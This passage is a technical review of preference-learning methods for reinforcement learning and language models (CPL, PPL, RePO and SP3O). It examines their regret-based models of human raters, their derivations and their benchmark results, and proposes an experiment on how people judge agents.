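Cho and colleagues say that CPL implicitly treats every segment as if the optimal policy had produced it. They call the resulting error likelihood mismatch and illustrate it with an agent that can go to one of two states, $s_1$ or $s_2$. State $s_2$ looks better under a weak policy, with a score of 10, but $s_1$ is better under the optimal policy, with a score of 20. If the learner isn't told which policy acted, it can receive one comparison favouring $s_2$ and another favouring $s_1$. According to Cho and colleagues, it then attributes the contradiction to chance in the environment and learns the wrong policy.

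To test this, suppose $s_1$ is worth 0 to the weak agent, which wastes the opportunity there, and $s_2$ is worth 10 to both agents. Moving to either state brings no immediate reward. The table gives the regret of each move, ignoring entropy.

| | Go to $s_1$ | Go to $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour follows | 0 | 10 |
| The weak policy follows | 20 | 10 |

Raters who follow the regret model use the first row regardless of which agent is acting. They prefer the move to $s_1$ in every comparison, so the contradiction never arises and CPL learns to go to $s_1$. The optimal advantage evaluates an action assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, even if the recorded agent acts badly, and CPL's recovery theorem allows segments from any policy.

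The contradiction does arise if raters use the second row for the weak agent. Suppose they compare single moves, and both moves in a pair come from the same agent. If three quarters of the pairs come from the weak agent, CPL with $\alpha = 1$ goes to $s_2$ 75% of the time, however many comparisons it is trained on. PPL can avoid this because it takes into account which answers concern the weak agent.

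Longer segments can remove the problem even without policy labels. If each segment also shows the next move, raters can see the weak agent's mistake in $s_1$, which has a regret of 20. Raters who follow the regret model then prefer the weak agent's segment through $s_2$ and the optimal agent's segment through $s_1$. CPL can fit both answers by making the mistake in $s_1$ improbable.

The example describes raters who judge an agent's present action more harshly because of mistakes they expect it to make later. It doesn't refute CPL, because Cho and colleagues had no human raters and so didn't test whether people do this.

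### Training with policy labels

PPL keeps CPL's logistic loss but changes the score of a segment. If $D_t$ is the expected discounted divergence after step $t$ between the behaviour policy and the learned policy $\pi$, the score is

$$u(\sigma) = \alpha \sum_t \left[\log \pi(a_t|s_t) - D_t\right].$$

Training therefore makes the preferred actions more likely. It also pulls $\pi$ towards the policy behind the preferred segment and pushes it away from the policy behind the rejected one, which Cho and colleagues call contrastive KL regularization.

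Calculating $D_t$ exactly would require running the behaviour policy many times from every recorded state. Cho and colleagues instead treat the rest of the segment as a single run, and average over the next $L$ steps without discounting:

$$D_t \approx \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_b(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}{\pi(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}.$$

With $L = 0$, the method is CPL. The labels are the probabilities that $\pi_b$ gave to the recorded actions, and engineers can save them when they collect the data. For old recordings without labels, Cho and colleagues set $\pi_b$ to 1, as if the behaviour policy always took the recorded action.

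With these shortcuts, the method differs considerably from the theory. The look-ahead uses only steps inside the segment, so the loss contains no estimate of what the agent does after the segment ends. With the pretend labels, PPL is CPL with different weights on the actions. The first action counts once, later actions count for more, and every action from position $L+1$ onwards counts twice. True labels add a fixed number to each segment's score, which changes the probability the model gives to an answer but not which actions the segment contains.

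### PPL's results against CPL

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on their own four MetaWorld datasets, where CPL had done worse than P-IQL. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks.

| Recordings and comparisons | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar policies, dense | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| Similar policies, sparse | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed policies, dense | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
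| Mixed policies, sparse | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL's lead over CPL grew from 17 and 21 points with similar policies to 23 and 26 with mixed ones, as the theory predicts. Much of the lead comes from one task, Bin Picking, where CPL succeeded between 1% and 27% of the time and PPL between 60% and 87%. Without that task, the leads are about 9, 13, 16 and 18 points. PPL used about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL and had a higher average on every dataset, but P-IQL scored higher in 10 of the 24 comparisons, including all four on Door Open. PPL earned the highest reward on Door Open yet often failed to open the door, and Cho and colleagues suspect that the task's reward is badly designed.

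Resolving likelihood mismatch can't explain the whole gain, because PPL was still well ahead when the recordings came from similar policies, where there is little for labels to distinguish. Replacing the true labels with pretend ones reduced performance only slightly on that data but much more on the mixed data, which is the best evidence that labels help.

The simulated rater is another problem for the explanation. Like Hejna and colleagues, Cho and colleagues generated the comparisons from an oracle's estimates of regret, so the rater assumed optimal behaviour after each segment, as CPL does. PPL outperformed CPL even though the comparisons fit CPL's model, so its advantage probably comes from how the extra term affects training. The term may keep the policy closer to the recorded actions, since the larger weights also strengthen the bias regularizer that both methods used.

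The gain nearly disappears on Hejna and colleagues' original datasets. PPL averaged 65.0% with dense comparisons and 63.1% with sparse ones, while CPL averaged 64.0% and 61.9% when Cho and colleagues reran it with the published code.

Labels are easiest to get when the agent keeps acting during training, because the policy it is running is known. Cho and colleagues trained PPL this way from scratch on five tasks, comparing segments from the newest policy with segments from one of the previous 25. Its average success rate was similar to that of PEBBLE, a method that learns a reward and begins with a period of unsupervised practice. PPL used 8.8% as many parameters, but its results depended heavily on which segments were selected for comparison.

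### Anticipation and counterfactual thinking

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, published in June 2026 by a team that includes Cho, carries the idea over to text. Its method is Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO). The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next piece of text, and a penalty keeps the model near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The derivation is the same as before, except for the reference policy in the first term:

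$$\text{regret} = -\alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\sum_{l \ge 1} \gamma^l\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_b \,\|\, \pi^*\right)\right].$$

The first term alone gives the reference-policy version of CPL.

The team concedes that likelihood mismatch from uncertain transitions does not arise in text, because adding a sentence to a text has only one possible result, so it argues from psychology instead. People judge unfinished work by imagining how it will continue, so they may prefer a promising half-solution to one that seems likely to fail, even though neither has produced any reward yet. If they imagine a bad continuation, their preference can reverse. People also compare what happened with what could have happened. A decision with a good outcome may look worse than one with a poorer outcome, if the first would usually have turned out badly and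 the second well. The paper cites psychological work on mental simulation and counterfactual thought by Tversky, Kahneman, Miller and Byrne.

Both observations count against the partial-return model, but neither favours PPL's score over CPL's. A rater might imagine the best continuation, the one this agent would produce, or the one they would write themselves. The possibility that the preference reverses fits Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return at least as well, since it uses the rater's own forecast. The argument from alternatives is mostly about separating decisions from luck, which the general definition of regret already does, and the argument also conflicts with the evidence of outcome bias. The team ran no experiment on how people judge unfinished text.

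### How well RePO works

The team trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For general conversation, it used 16,000 pairs of answers written by four other Qwen models, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. For mathematics, it used more than 60,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, written by a single model. The main baselines were DPO and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO learns from individual answers labelled good or bad, using a loss inspired by research on how people weigh gains and losses.

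AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a fixed opponent. GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO, pretend labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| 1.7B, Arena-Hard | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
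| 1.7B, GSM8K | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| 1.7B, MATH | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| 4B, Arena-Hard | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| 4B, GSM8K | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| 4B, MATH | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 65.7 |

RePO beats DPO in all seven rows, sometimes by a wide margin, but KTO beats RePO in four of them. KTO contains no model of regret, so good results on these tests are weak evidence about how people judge. The mathematics comparison was also uneven because the team tuned the training settings only for RePO, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the baselines. True labels made no difference in mathematics, where one model had written every solution.

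More importantly, nearly all of these comparisons were between complete answers to the same prompt. The judges had no later steps to anticipate, so the tests provide little evidence about unfinished reasoning, where the psychological argument applies.

One experiment came closer. The team cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added as many as 30,000 pairs in which the complete solution was preferred to the shortened one. On the smaller model, DPO's GSM8K score rose from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's barely changed, from 80.5% to 80.3%. The team concludes that RePO has a built-in preference for finished solutions. But in the main results DPO had scored 77.3% without the extra pairs, so much of its apparent gain may be variation between training runs.

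The theoretical argument for this built-in preference also has a gap. A lemma in the paper states that a correct final step has no more regret than an earlier step has on average, provided the behaviour policy is closer to the optimal policy than to the reference. The proof drops a minus sign, and the lemma can fail. For example, if the optimal policy generated the text and the reference policy already gives the final step the right probability, the final step has zero regret. If an earlier step had two options, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the optimal policy and 0.5 each under the reference, its average regret is lower, at −0.37 when $\alpha = 1$.

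### A score between partial return and regret

*SP3O* (August 2026) also assumes that raters think about what the current policy will do next, but it drops the comparison with optimal behaviour. For a segment of $L$ steps, numbered from 1, the score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{L-1}\left[Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_L,a_L) + \xi\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that produced both segments, and $\xi$ is the rater's error in forecasting its future, which can be systematic but has a maximum size $\nu$. The score is a bootstrapped return whose forecast has to be roughly right. (The regret formula printed in the paper has its sign reversed, so it would favour the segment with more regret.)

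Forecasting the current policy asks less of raters than knowing the optimal one. It also suits the learning method, which improves the policy in small steps:

1. Run the current policy and cut its behaviour into segments.
2. Ask for several answers about each pair, and convert the share of votes into a difference in scores. If 40 of 50 answers favour the first segment, the difference is $\log(40/10) = 1.39$.
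3. Adjust the policy to make actions in the higher-scoring segments more likely, limiting the size of each change as PPO does.
4. Repeat with the new policy.

To make a small improvement, the learner needs to know how changing one action would affect the return of its current policy. *SP3O* proves that the scores provide this information if the policy being adjusted also produced the segments, because the gradient calculated from segments then equals the gradient for the whole task up to a constant factor. As the policy improves, so do the continuations that raters have to imagine. This doesn't happen in CPL and offline PPL, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons.

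Longer segments reduce the effect of the rater's forecasting errors but leave fewer segments for the same viewing time. If raters watch $N$ steps in total, the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, lengthening segments from 5 steps to 50 reduces the weight on the forecasting error from 0.96 to 0.61 but roughly triples the first term. In a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with the amount of behaviour raters could watch.

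The method did well on long tasks. In three simulated walking, running and swimming tasks, it beat three other methods that learn without a reward model, including an online form of DPO, at the longest time limit tested. This held for at least one of the three segment lengths in each task, but not all. In a second test, a 6-billion-parameter language model learned to write less toxic text from comparisons of single sentences. The method beat online DPO and roughly matched another method, P3O, when texts were 64 tokens long. With 128 or 256 tokens, it reduced toxicity faster while the other two slowed down.

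Neither test shows that people judge this way. In the robot tasks, the simulated rater's "forecast" was the reward the agent went on to collect. In the language task, a classifier scored each sentence for toxicity and made no forecast. The paper did not compare the method with CPL or PPL. The method also needs new comparisons throughout training, which makes using human raters expensive.

### One pair of segments under each model

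Suppose the coin-tossing agent produces two segments in the grid. In the first, it tosses heads twice and goes from B1 through B2 to C2. In the second, it starts in C3, waits once and then enters the goal. The agent's own values are −2 in C3, −4 in C2 and −6 in B2. The table again ignores discounting and entropy.

| Model | First segment | Second segment | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
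| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret, optimal behaviour afterwards (CPL) | regret 0 | regret 1 | 73% |
| Behaviour-policy regret (PPL) | regret 5 | regret 2 | 5% |
| SP3O's score | −6 | −2 | 2% |

Ordinary regret ranks the first segment higher because both of its steps were optimal, while the second segment wasted a step. The other two forward-looking scores rank the second segment higher because a hesitant agent in C2 still has a slow journey ahead.

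Behaviour-policy regret counts some of that journey twice. After its first step, the agent is in B2 and can expect to waste three steps on the way to the goal. After its second, it is in C2 and can expect to waste two, which were already part of the three. In a segment of 64 steps, the formula could count the same future delay 64 times. SP3O's score counts it once, at the end. PPL's training loss avoids the extreme case by averaging over a few steps inside the segment, but this also removes the future it was supposed to account for.

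### Does the rater know who is acting?

The main objection to PPL's account of judgement is that a rater seldom knows which policy is acting. A few seconds of video of a robot arm don't show how often its policy succeeds, and only the learner receives the policy labels. If the rater imagines the same competent agent behind every clip, correcting for each agent's real future mistakes introduces an error. The pretend labels don't answer this objection either, since they only stand in for information the learner lacks.

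*SP3O* gives the best reply, which is that the behaviour itself gives clues about what the agent will do next. An arm that fumbles for the handle will probably fumble again. This is more plausible when a rater sees many clips of one agent than when each clip comes from a different source. In the delivery game, people had no driver to form an opinion about, but the optimal value of a segment's end state still helped to predict their answers. So people don't need to know the policy to look ahead, though they might use that knowledge if they had it.

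An experiment could test this by giving people that knowledge. Participants could learn the delivery game, then watch a red van whose driver always takes the best route and a blue van whose driver tosses a coin before each move. They would then compare identical drives, one by each van. In the small grid, the models make these predictions:

| Drive shown for both vans | Partial return or ordinary regret | Behaviour-policy regret | SP3O's score |
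|---|---|---|---|
| B2 to C2 | 50% choose red | 88% | 88% |
| B1 through B2 to C2 | 50% choose red | 99% | 88% |

A preference for the red van would show that the driver matters, and a stronger preference for longer drives with the same ending would favour behaviour-policy regret over SP3O's score. People might also choose red because they like the better driver. To check for that, experimenters could tell half the participants that an expert will take over both vans when the drive ends. Under SP3O's score, these participants' preference for red would disappear if they were only anticipating the rest of the journey. Each group would need far more than the ten or so people in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, since the 88% and 99% predictions assume that people make errors at exactly the rate the formula gives.
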